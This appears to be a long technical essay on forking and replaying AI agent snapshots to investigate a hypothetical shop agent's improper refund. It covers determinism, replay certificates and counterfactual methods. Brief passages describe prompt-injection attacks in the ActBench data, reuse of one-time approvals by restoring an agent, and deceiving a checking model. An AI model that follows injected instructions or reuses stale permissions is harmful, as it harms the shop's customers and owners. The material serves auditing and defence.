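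Neon and Dolt are both databases that support branching. Neon supplies the database branches for Replit's checkpoints, and Dolt offers branching and merging like Git's. Guo and colleagues note that Planarian can connect to both. An inspector who branches the order database at 9:59:59 can give each fork its own branch to read and write freely. Unlike recorded answers, a branch applies the same transaction rules as the original, so the inspector could even test whether two sessions running at once would break the shop's 500-dollar limit.

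Recorded answers take the least work of the three. They work only until the fork makes a new request, but that is enough for some questions. For example, if the fork without the waiver note makes the same lookups as the original agent and then requests the same payment, the inspector has the answer without needing a working payment service.

A repeated request may not match its recording, because a restored agent tends to make up a new reference number. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program between the agent and its tools that uses a small language model to compare the new request with the recorded one. If only details such as the reference number differ, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without sending any money. If the amount or the recipient differs, it blocks the request until somebody explicitly declares a new branch. They have not built ACRFence yet, and they note that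 the model could make mistakes or be misled by a request written to deceive it.

ACRFence is meant to prevent accidental repeats during recovery. When an inspector forks an agent, a request to pay 150 dollars instead of 400 may be the result they hoped to see. Declaring a new branch does not make that request safe to send, so the inspector needs a simulated payment service.

A simulator has to keep a record of what it has done. If it confirms a payment of 150 dollars and then reports that the customer has received nothing, the agent may pay again. It also has to resemble the real service in the ways that matter to the question being tested. A simulator that approves every payment is enough to test whether the agent would pay 400 dollars, but not how it would handle the payment company's fraud checks. Copying a sandbox cannot capture remote services, and DAPLab says it is still working on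 them with a company called Veris.ai.

The shop's inspector can combine a branch of the order database, a simulated payment service and recorded answers for services that only provide information. All the forks, including the control, should use the same set. A fault in a stand-in then affects every fork, but it can still hide a difference between them, for example if the payment simulator returns an error that stops them all from paying.

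### Keeping a fork from paying again

Cutting a fork off from the payment service takes care, because a full snapshot copies any credentials in the agent's memory and files. Zheng and colleagues show how a restore can bring back permissions that should be gone. In their example, an employee has an agent obtain a manager's one-time approval to delete a customer's data, and the agent uses it. The employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval and has it delete a different customer's data with the same approval. In their experiment, this worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine. When the service kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt to reuse one.

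If the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above 300 dollars, a fork taken after the approval but before the payment would contain a permission that may still work. The inspector should therefore remove or replace the credentials in every fork, and also block the fork's route to the real payment service in case any are missed.

The inspector has to block the network before the restored processes resume, because they continue from where they stopped and one of them may have been about to send a payment. CRIU can run a script after it rebuilds the processes and before it lets them continue. Planarian uses such a script to clear its memory marks, and the inspector could use one to check that the network is blocked.

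The fork does need one outside service, the model. DeltaBox keeps the connections to the model in a separate program that it leaves out of its snapshots, and all the forks in one virtual machine share that program. Repeating a model request costs money but does not harm anyone's account.

The model's server often keeps intermediate results computed for earlier text so that it can reuse them, and these may remain after a rollback and affect later runs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit in which results left over from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request no longer contained the abandoned text. The waiver note could therefore still influence a fork from which the inspector had deleted it. If the shop runs its own model, the inspector can clear the stored results before each fork. With a hosted model, only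 the provider can clear them, so the inspector's best option is probably to start each fork as a new session.

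## Whether a restored copy behaves like the original

An inspector can restore every file, process and note and still get a copy that acts differently from the original. The snapshot may have left something out, or the agent may have been likely to choose differently on another try anyway. The inspector has to distinguish between these explanations before concluding that the waiver note caused the refund.

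### Three claims about a copy

Pakhomov and Nijkamp separate three claims that the word "faithful" tends to blur:

1. Restoration: the copy's files, data and processes match the original's at the moment of the snapshot.
2. Exact replay: given the same decisions and the same random numbers, the copy goes on to do exactly what the original did, down to the last byte.
3. Equal distribution: with fresh random numbers in every run, the copy does each thing as often as the original would have.

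Equal distribution does not require exact replay. Two fair coins have the same distribution, but they will rarely give the same ten tosses.

An auditor who wants to know what the memory store returned at 10:00:00 needs only restoration. An engineer needs exact replay to reproduce a bug in the harness or to find the first point where a changed copy departs from the original run. An inspector also needs exact replay to show that this particular refund would not have happened without the note. Showing that the note makes such refunds more likely requires equal distribution and many runs. Which of these an inspector can get depends largely on the model.

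### The model as a part to save

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the scores become probabilities, and a program called the decoder picks one token, often at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write an agent's output at one step as

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

Here S is the agent's state, which the harness turns into the context, P is the model's probabilities for the next token, and D is the decoder with its settings. R is the state of the pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. If all of these, the model's weights and the hardware's arithmetic stay the same, the output stays the same. Without R, the output is only a sample from a distribution.

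A single token can decide which action an agent takes. Hydari and Iqbal also use a refund dispute as their example, in which the same message may lead one run to ask the customer a question, another to check the account and another to hand the case to a person. Fixing the seed does not control the other sources of variation they list, which include the retrieved notes, the rules for parsing the model's output, timeouts and live data.

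For the model's part of the snapshot, the shop should record the exact version, preferably by a dated identifier, and every setting it sent. If the shop runs the model itself, it should also save R, which it can't see when a provider hosts the model.

Setting the temperature to zero should make R irrelevant, because the decoder then always takes the most probable token. Some providers no longer allow this. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, version 2026-10-21 of its API rejects any request that sets temperature or two related settings. Under earlier versions, Claude 4.7 and later models rejected values other than the default. An old snapshot can therefore contain a setting that now makes requests fail, even if the model is still running.

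### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Hosted models give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a language model's output can vary for the same input mainly because a server processes requests from several users together, in batches. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums, which sets the order of the additions and can change the result. The usual explanation, that the many parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish and so add numbers in an unpredictable order, is mostly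 wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives identical bits every time.

The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests always produces the same answers, but a customer controls only one of those requests. The refund decision at 10:00:03 could have depended very slightly on how many other people were using the model at that moment, and the shop can't capture their requests in a snapshot.

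To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time to generate 1,000 short answers rose from 26 seconds to 55, then fell to 42 after the researchers improved one component.

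The birthplace example used a single prompt, and the difference in wording was harmless. Rounding is more likely to change a close decision. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) cites research in which answers diverged where the two most probable tokens were within a fraction of a percent of each other. If the model strongly favoured paying, rounding alone would probably not have changed the decision, but it could have if the choice was close or if an earlier change of wording led the reasoning elsewhere.

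Cooper and colleagues address another cause, differences between types of GPU. They ran seven matrix problems on three types of NVIDIA GPU. An existing method, which computes at higher precision to keep rounding errors small, did not give identical results on all three for any of the problems. Their own method, which fixes the order of additions by the shape of the problem alone, gave identical results for all seven and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the existing one. The guarantee covers the model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic, but other parts may still vary from one GPU type to another.

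They also found that a change of date can look like a hardware effect, a false alarm that an inspector could easily repeat. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and in tests that ran over two calendar days, the date alone made up to 37.6% of prompts diverge between GPUs. When the inspector sets the clock back so that words such as "now" refer to the original time, that clock has to supply the template's date too.

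Other groups have made deterministic answers easier to get or reduced the computation they need. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding Thinking Machines Lab's approach to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a system that lets the server answer quickly, checks the answer against a deterministic rerun and rolls back if they differ. Only requests that need determinism incur the extra computation. These methods help owners who run the model themselves, but customers of a hosted model have to wait for the provider to adopt them.

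In very small tests, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model pairs of identical requests with the same seed at temperature 1, and none of the four pairs of answers matched. They could not determine whether the service had discarded the seed without reporting it. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls reproduced exactly. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, likewise found that a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly if it handles one request at a time. For hosted models, Shah's tool measures how often the replayed agent chooses the recorded action, without guaranteeing a match.

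For most inspectors, this rules out exact replay when the model is called again. At best, a fork's outputs will follow the same distribution as the original's, and even that isn't guaranteed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the rounding problem as a shift in the model's token probabilities, which could also affect answers above temperature zero. Forks run on a quiet server at night might then have slightly different probabilities from an original run at a busier hour. The shift is probably small compared with ordinary sampling variation, and alternating control forks with changed forks would spread it across both groups.

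### Reasoning that the provider holds

Claude's reasoning, like that of the OpenAI models behind Codex, comes back encrypted, in a field Anthropic calls a signature. According to Anthropic's October 2025 documentation, a different model writes the readable summary, so the summary may leave out the important sentence about the waiver note.

According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the provider uses the signature to verify that Claude wrote the reasoning, so an inspector cannot rewrite it. The inspector can drop the whole block in an ordinary conversation, but not when the agent is using tools with this kind of reasoning, as the shop's agent is at 10:00:02, after the memory lookup. A snapshot from before 10:00:00 avoids the problem because the model has not yet reasoned about the note.

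OpenAI's *Conversation state* shows how customers can keep the whole history themselves, including encrypted reasoning, or leave it with OpenAI. If the shop leaves it with OpenAI, its snapshot contains a reference number, and the fork depends on OpenAI still having the response it refers to. Switching later may not work. In a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer reports being unable to retrieve the encrypted reasoning for a response that OpenAI had stored. OpenAI may have changed this since, but an owner who expects inspections should keep the history from the start.

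Another problem with continuing from a reference number is that the standing instructions from the earlier response do not carry over to the next one, as OpenAI's *Compact a response* explains. A fork that supplies only the number runs without the shop's refund policy, and the inspector may attribute the resulting change in behavior to the missing note.

### When the provider retires the model

A complete snapshot is of little use for forking once its model is retired, because requests to the model then fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and has scheduled Claude Opus 4.5 for retirement on 22 January 2027. It promises to keep its newest models available for only about a year, so Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, will stay available until at least 22 September 2027. Cloud companies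 such as Amazon set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, so a model may last longer there, though on different servers.

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three months' for specialised versions. Preview models can be shut down with as little as two weeks' notice. The GPT-5 and o3 snapshots are due to shut down on 11 December 2026. A customer's fine-tuned model is shut down along with its base model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

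A provider can keep a model's weights after it stops serving the model. Anthropic pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen nothing comparable from other labs. OpenAI's retirement policy contains no such pledge.

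Anthropic could rerun an old agent from stored weights, but a customer can't without the company's help. The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can request access, but the company does not promise the same for other models.

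None of this affects an investigation that starts the next day, but it probably does affect an auditor or a court that asks about the refund two years later. Testing the replacement model would show how that model treats the note, not how the original treated it. If the shop thinks a case may matter later, it should run the forks while the original model is available and keep the results.

### Five copies that agreed with each other and not with the original

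Randomness outside the model also affects an agent. To study it, Pakhomov and Nijkamp replaced the model with a fixed script that knew the right answers. They used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment in which an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools. The tools failed at random, in 5% of calls in one condition and 20% in the other, and the script tried each slot up to ten times.

The researchers saved 24 states across six subject areas, with either 5 or 21 hidden slots, either a third or two thirds of the way through. They had already tested their snapshots in the usual way, by restoring five copies of a state and comparing hashes. With the random failures switched off, every state passed. The test also caught all 45 small changes they made on purpose, so it worked well on whatever the snapshot contained.

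In the first experiment, which used no seeds, the copies had identical hashes but then behaved differently from one another in 17 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 22 at the higher. An inspector who restored several copies would notice the differences. In a second experiment, each run started from a fixed seed, and the problem became much harder to see. The table shows how many of the 24 states had a mismatch.

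| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by replaying the recorded actions | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored copy, same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies with one another, same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored copy, with the random stream's position saved | 0 | 0 |
| Final score, in any of these | 0 | 0 |

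The seed fixes a list of random numbers, which the program uses in order. Suppose the live run has used twelve numbers when the researchers take the snapshot. The live run continues with the thirteenth, but the restored copy runs in a new process with the same seed, so it starts again from the first number and its tools fail in different places. The snapshot did not record the position in the list. Once the researchers saved the position and restored it before each continuation, every copy matched the live run.

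All five copies agree with one another because they start from the first number, so they share the same error. Comparing them can expose damage that varies between restores, but not damage common to every restore. The seed also did not make the copies more faithful to the live run. They differed from it in 38% and 83% of states, while unrelated random sequences would have differed in about 45% and 84%.

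The final scores all matched because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded, so a run with three failed calls ended with the same completed grid as a run with none. The shop could be misled in the same way if it checked only the final balance. If the payment tool times out and the agent tries again, the customer still gets a refund, but the balance won't show that this run sent two requests while another sent one.

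The experiment's 24 states came from a fixed design, not a random sample. It also included no model to react to a failed tool, so it does not show that a real agent would have decided differently. Some probably would, since agents often change their plans after an error, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this. They added the comparison among seeded copies after seeing earlier results, and only later chose to treat the runs with a separate seed for each state as the main ones. That choice did not exaggerate the effect, since using a single seed for all states produced more mismatches (18 and 24 of 24). Saving the random position fixed one omission, but there may have been others.

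In a smaller check in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, all 25 restored copies matched their originals. At first, restoring the database files had no effect because the program kept using a copy it already held in memory. The program raised no error, and only comparing the restored data with the expected data revealed the problem.

### Copies that share random numbers and keys

Restoring the saved random position is right for exact replay but for almost nothing else. Suppose the shop runs its own model and the inspector starts 50 unedited forks to see how often the agent pays. If every fork resumes with the same seed at the same position, all 50 may do the same thing, and "50 of 50 paid" would then be one observation repeated 50 times. Something similar happened in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's single-seed runs, where 24 states produced only four distinct live sequences of tool failures. Estimating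 how often the agent pays requires a different seed for each fork.

A full copy of a virtual machine includes its existing credentials, and any keys the copies make afterwards may also be identical, because their random number generators resume from the same state. Some common digital signature schemes need a new random number for each signature. If two copies sign different messages with the same key and the same random number, anyone who sees both signatures can work out the private key.

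Virtualisation software can signal to a restored machine that it is a copy, and recent versions of Linux respond by reseeding the operating system's random number generator. A program that keeps its own generator in memory may not receive this signal.

Duplicated numbers can also spoil the experiment without breaching security. If the shop's harness generates a random reference number for each payment, two forks may generate the same one. A shared simulated payment service would then treat the second payment as a repeat of the first and return the first fork's confirmation. The inspector should give each fork its own simulator and new keys, and a new seed unless the aim is exact replay.

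### A replay certificate for the refund

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by forking it should publish a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. The essential part is the live-versus-restored check, which compares an unedited restored copy with a run that was never restored, either the live run or one rebuilt by replaying the recorded actions from the start.

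The review found no measurement of whether a restored copy behaves like the original in any of the methods it covered, including several that rerun agents from the middle of a task. The closest was a study by Min and colleagues that replayed recorded commands and compared hashes of the task and the command list. Those hashes would match even if the same commands had produced different results.

Without the certificate, the inspector can still learn what the note does in the restored state by starting both the control fork and the fork without the note from that state and comparing them. But the result may not apply to the original agent that paid the customer.

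The shop can test this in two stages. In the first, a program feeds the restored copy the model's recorded answers, and the inspector compares every tool reply with the original log. No hosted model is involved, so the replies should match exactly. This would catch the rebuilt index from the earlier example. Copies with that index would all find nothing and so match one another, but the log shows that the original search at 10:00:00 returned the deleted waiver note.

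In the second stage the model makes its own decisions. The original run happened only once, so it cannot supply a frequency, and the inspector needs a reference that can be repeated. One group of runs starts from the restored snapshot and another from a session rebuilt by replaying its recorded actions, both with the same stand-ins for remote services. The inspector picks the measure and the largest acceptable difference before seeing any results. A certificate might look like this, with invented numbers:

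| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Number 812, from 9:59:59, with the random-stream position |
| Model | Dated identifier, effort level and interface version; hosted, so no seed |
| Left out | The provider's internal state; the payment service, which a simulator replaces |
| Restores | 52 attempted, 2 failed |
| Exact replay with recorded answers | 50 of 50 copies matched the log at every tool call |
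| Request for a 400-dollar payment, model deciding | 41 of 50 restored runs, 43 of 50 rebuilt runs |
| Largest acceptable difference | 10 percentage points |
| Test of the check itself | Flagged all 5 copies with a deliberately wrong refund limit |

The restored copy passes the first stage but not the second, although 82% and 86% look close. To pass, the whole 95% interval for the difference between the restored and rebuilt runs has to fit inside the margin, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. With 50 runs in each group, the interval goes from about 18 points below to 10 points above, so the restored copy might be considerably less willing to pay. With 400 runs in each group and the same percentages, it would go from about 9 points below to 1 above, and the copy would pass. A tighter margin requires many more runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that a 5-point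 margin would take about 1,500 independent pairs of runs in an experiment they have designed but not run.

The entry for failed restores matters because copies that fail to start may differ from those that start. The deliberately wrong copies are needed to show that the check can detect a fault, because a check that passes every copy would also give a perfect score.

If only 1 of the 50 restored runs and 1 of the 50 rebuilt runs had asked for the payment, the two groups would agree, but the inspector should still be concerned. The original refund may have been a rare accident, or both ways of reaching 9:59:59 may leave out the same thing, such as the date in the prompt. The inspector should look for such an omission before starting any fork without the note.

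## What a fork with a changed input can show

Once the restored copy passes its checks, the inspector can start forks without the waiver note. What those forks can show depends on which of three similar-sounding questions the inspector is asking:

1. Do refunds go together with waiver notes? Past transcripts can answer this, and the answer is a correlation.
2. How often would the agent pay if the note were missing? Forks from one snapshot can answer this. Removing the note is an intervention, and the result is a rate over many runs.
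3. Would the agent have paid at 10:00:04, on that very run, if the note had been missing and every chance event had turned out the same? This is a counterfactual in the strict sense of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causation.

The name "counterfactual inspection" uses "counterfactual" more loosely, since most forking experiments are interventions. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a model that gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. They change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue. In the intervention, which uses fresh random numbers, the model thanks the user for asking and asks for theirs. In the counterfactual, which reuses the random numbers from the original answer, it adds that purple is the colour of lavender, so the sentence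 keeps its original form.

### Why transcripts are not enough

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to find a cause from transcripts alone. They asked which channel carries the instructions that lead agents into unsafe acts, using ActBench, a collection of 24,000 recorded runs, many with a hidden malicious instruction. In 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks they could classify, the instruction arrived in a reply from an outside service. In the rest, it was in a local file, the agent's memory or a tool description.

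Most successful attacks came through service replies, but ActBench's designers also put the instruction there in 225 of the 266 classified tasks (84.6%), so the two shares roughly match. After adjusting for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp got an odds ratio of 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the channels, so the data are compatible with service replies being either safer or more dangerous.

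They also looked only at runs in which they could find the moment the agent first saw the instruction. In those runs, the local channels led to unsafe acts more often than the services did (66% against 58%). But they could find that moment in 97% of the service runs and only 69% of the local runs, so the two groups were not comparable. The 69% was just below the 70% minimum they had set before computing any outcomes, so they said these data could not answer the question.

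The shop's transcripts could mislead in the same way. If staff write waiver notes mainly for long-standing customers with large orders, refunds will be more common in transcripts with notes even if the agent ignores the notes. Forks avoid this problem because the customer, the order and the complaint are the same in every copy.

### Four edits to the agent's history

The inspector still has to decide what to change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to edit the history an agent sees, each suited to a different explanation of its behaviour:

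| Edit | What changes | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | The inspector corrects an error or substitutes a flawless history | The note now reads "the standard refund limit applies" |
| Changed attribution | The text stays identical but comes from a different source | The waiver sentence appears in the customer's message instead of the memory store |
| Length-matched filler | Harmless text takes up the same number of tokens and turns | A note about delivery times replaces the waiver |
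| Injected error | The inspector adds a mistake, an outdated value or a faulty summary | A customer who had no waiver note now has one |

Changing the stated source of a claim can greatly affect whether a model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who presented identical wrong claims either as a model's own reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claims differed by 23 to 93 percentage points.

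*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes methods that delete, replace or neutralise one event, continue the run from there and measure how much the outcome changes. Deletion is the simplest of these but the hardest to interpret, because it removes several things at once: the note's wording, its length and the fact that the customer had a note.

### Sixty forks of the refund

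Suppose the inspector runs three groups of 20 forks from the snapshot at 9:59:59, each with its own random numbers and a simulated payment service:

| Group | Forks that request the 400-dollar payment |
|---|---|
| Original waiver note | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| No note | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Irrelevant note of equal length in its place | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The difference between the first two groups is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one set of forks to another, is

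√(0.85 × 0.15 / 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 20) ≈ 0.13

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 0.30 to 0.80. This formula is rough for groups as small as 20. A better method at this size, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates, gives about 0.25 to 0.73. Both intervals exclude zero, so removing the note makes this agent less likely to pay.

In the third group, where the note was about something else, the agent paid almost as often as when the note told it to waive the limit. The difference is only 0.05, with an interval from about −0.19 to 0.28. The presence of a note seems to account for most of the effect. Perhaps the agent treats a customer without notes as a stranger and asks for a receipt first. Without the third group, the inspector would probably report that the agent paid because of the waiver.

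If the shop regards the refund as a mistake and bans waiver notes, customers with other notes may still get refunds 80% of the time. The shop should instead compare how the agent treats customers with and without notes.

The waiver's wording may still have some effect, since the interval includes effects as large as 28 points. If the true rates are 85% and 80%, the inspector would need about 900 forks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

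More forks reduce only the random error. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which forks coding agents to train them, warns that averaging more samples cannot generally remove a systematic shift caused by imperfect replay. If every fork has the wrong refund limit, running 900 forks will give a precise estimate of the agent's behavior under that limit, not under the correct one.

### What the agent is shown and what happened to the world

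An event can affect an agent through what the agent reads about it and through the changes the event made to the world. The total effect includes every route, while a direct effect includes only one, with the others held fixed. Chatzi and colleagues measured both in a model generating fictional census records. To measure the total effect on income, they changed a person's sex and let the model regenerate everything that followed, including occupation and income. To measure the direct effect, they made the same change but regenerated only the income, keeping the other details fixed. The total effect varied more from person to person.

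According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, an inspector who edits an agent's history but leaves its files and databases alone measures a direct effect, namely that of what the agent is shown, given the world as it is. Suppose the customer writes again an hour after the refund to ask for a replacement, and the agent refuses. The inspector suspects that the refund caused the refusal. The refund is on record both in the memory store, as "refund done", and in the order database, and changing each separately gives four kinds of fork:

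| Memory store | Order database | What the fork shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund done" | 400 dollars refunded | What the agent does in the original situation (the control) |
| Note deleted | 400 dollars refunded | What the memory note adds when the database also shows the refund |
| "Refund done" | No refund | Which record the agent trusts when they disagree |
| Note deleted | No refund | What the agent does if neither record shows a refund |

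If the inspector deletes only the note and the agent still refuses, the refund may well be the reason, because the agent can see it in the database. To estimate the refund's total effect, the inspector has to compare the top row with the bottom one and remove any other trace of the refund, such as the payment confirmation in the context. The inspector could instead fork from before 10:00:04 and prevent the payment. This keeps the records consistent but lets the conversation take a different course.

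The two middle rows are hard to interpret because the memory contradicts the database. An agent that notices the conflict may pass the case to a staff member, which shows how it handles conflicting records but little about refunds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about a version of this problem in which the experimenter repairs the history but not the damage in the world, leaving the agent in a situation that would not have arisen with or without the error.

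A contradiction already in the original run, such as the deleted waiver that remained in the search index, should stay in the control because it may be part of the cause.

### The same run with the same luck

The 60 forks measure how often the agent pays, but not whether the original run would have ended differently. To determine that, the inspector has to reuse the original run's random draws, which is possible if all the randomness in the model's choices can be separated from everything else.

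Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, and Chatzi and colleagues independently did this with the Gumbel-max trick. The decoder adds a random number Uₜ to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum:

next token = the token t with the largest log P(t | S) + Uₜ

S is the agent's state, as before. If the random numbers Uₜ follow the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, each token is chosen with exactly the right probability. All the randomness in the choice comes from Uₜ, so the inspector can change S, keep Uₜ the same and see which token is chosen.

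Suppose, to simplify, that the agent decides with a single token, either "pay" or "refuse", and that the original run drew 0.2 for "pay" and 0.9 for "refuse":

| | Pay | Refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the note (85% and 15%) | −0.16 + 0.2 = 0.04 | −1.90 + 0.9 = −1.00 | Pays |
| Without the note (30% and 70%) | −1.20 + 0.2 = −1.00 | −0.36 + 0.9 = 0.54 | Refuses |

On this run, the agent would have refused without the note. If it had drawn 2.0 for "pay", it would have paid either way.

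Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little storage. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text with no such record. They work out which random numbers could have produced it and sample from those, which gives a range of possible counterfactuals. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) also uses recorded noise, to rewrite a student's essay for a different target score. All three methods require the model's full token probabilities, which customers of a hosted model usually do not receive, so they suit organizations that run their own model.

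Even with the probabilities, the answer depends on an assumption about the decoder. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two descriptions of a system can match on every possible intervention but differ on counterfactuals. Suppose there are 100 equally likely random draws, and the agent pays in 85 of them with the note and in 30 without it. If those 30 are all among the 85, the note made the difference in 55 of the 85 runs that paid, or 65%. But up to 15 of the 30 could be draws in which the agent pays only without the note. The note would then have made the difference in 70 of the 85, or 82%. Forking with new random draws cannot distinguish these cases, however many forks are run.

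With two options, the Gumbel method always gives the lower figure, because it changes the original choice only if the new probabilities favour the alternative more strongly than before. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a modelling choice that may not suit every application. Whether a particular run would have paid thus depends partly on how the decoder turns random numbers into tokens, a detail that does not affect how often the agent pays.

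Holding the random numbers fixed gets harder as the run continues, because once the changed fork writes a longer sentence than the original, the numbers no longer line up with the same parts of the text. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) label each random number by turn, line and position within the line, so that the two forks line up again at the next line. They used this method to train search agents, which need to learn which of their decisions helped. They measured the effect of 1,036 decisions with 128 reruns each, then compared the results with estimates from pairs of forks, which took less computation. Among the decisions that mattered, pairs with independent random numbers got the direction of the effect wrong 21.7% of the time, compared with 6.9% for their method.

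Shared randomness helped most with decisions that had little effect, where an inspector is most likely to mistake chance for a cause. The correlation between the two forks' outcomes was 0.72 for these decisions and 0.21 for those with the largest effects. Surio and colleagues tested agents that made at most eight search calls, and they expect the benefit to shrink in longer runs.

Tools add randomness of their own, such as timeouts. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a small agent in a simulated back office whose tools include refunds, and tied each chance event to the tool, the record and the number of times the agent had repeated the call. When two forks each try to refund order 7731 for the first time, either both therefore time out or neither does. If such chance events account for a third of the variation in outcomes, forks that don't share them need one and a half times as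 many runs for an equally precise comparison. Sakib notes that pairing forks this way worsens an estimate of the overall success rate, because the runs sample fewer chance events, so an inspector should draw new ones for every pair.

The same words can also mean different things after the change. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which the agent picks option 2, hiding from a bear. In a changed scene with a lion, option 2 means facing the animal. The Gumbel method makes option 2 more likely because the agent chose it before, although a cautious agent would now choose something else. The paper's method instead classifies actions by meaning, here as cautious or courageous, and carries the classification over to the new scene. It needs only samples of the model's output, so it works with hosted models.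 A person can choose the categories, or a second language model can find them and sort the actions. In the shop, the categories might be paying in full, paying in part, asking for a receipt and refusing.

### Which step caused the failure

An inspector who has no suspect yet can test every step in turn. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, or CAR, represents an agent's run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

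Here s₀ is the starting state, aₖ is the action at step k and oₖ is the tool's reply. The model draws each action from its probabilities given sₖ, which is everything it can see at that step. The number y scores the outcome from 0 to 1 by a rule the user supplies, such as 1 if the customer got an improper refund. CAR offers five operations:

| Operation | What it changes | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
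| Resample | Draws the action again from the same model | The agent decides again at 10:00:03 |
| Set the action | Forces a particular action | The agent asks for a receipt |
| Set the observation | Replaces a tool's reply | The memory lookup finds no note |
| Edit the context | Changes the history | The customer's message no longer mentions a refund |
| Change the policy | Uses another model from that step on | A newer model handles the rest |

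After any of these, the agent remakes all its later decisions, and CAR repeats the continuation many times to get a distribution of outcomes. Resampling changes only the random draws, so it measures how much the outcome depended on chance from that step on.

CAR resamples each step in turn while keeping the earlier ones as they were. However, redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, because each later action depends on what came before. Suppose the agent greets the customer, decides on a refund and then confirms it, and that it would choose the refund in 40% of tries:

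| Step redrawn | Refund rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Greeting | 40% |
| Decision | 40% |
| Confirmation | 100% |

The greeting appears to matter as much as the decision, but only because redrawing it lets the agent decide again. Shah's point-of-commitment rule therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is the decision, after which no redraw can prevent the refund.

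The rule finds the last step at which chance could have changed the outcome, which may not be the cause the inspector is looking for. If the waiver note made the agent pay every time, redrawing the decision would change nothing, and the rule would pick an earlier step, such as the choice to look in the memory store, or no step at all. The inspector can identify the note as the cause only by replacing the lookup's result. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out that CAR also misses causes inside a single tool call, because a change within a call is not a step. If the model asked for 40 dollars and the harness sent 400, redrawing steps would not reveal the harness's error.

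### When two causes act together

Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. Shah tested CAR on an artificial case of this kind, whose formula implies that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time:

| Steps kept as they were in the failed run | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Only the first | 0.30 |
| Only the second | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

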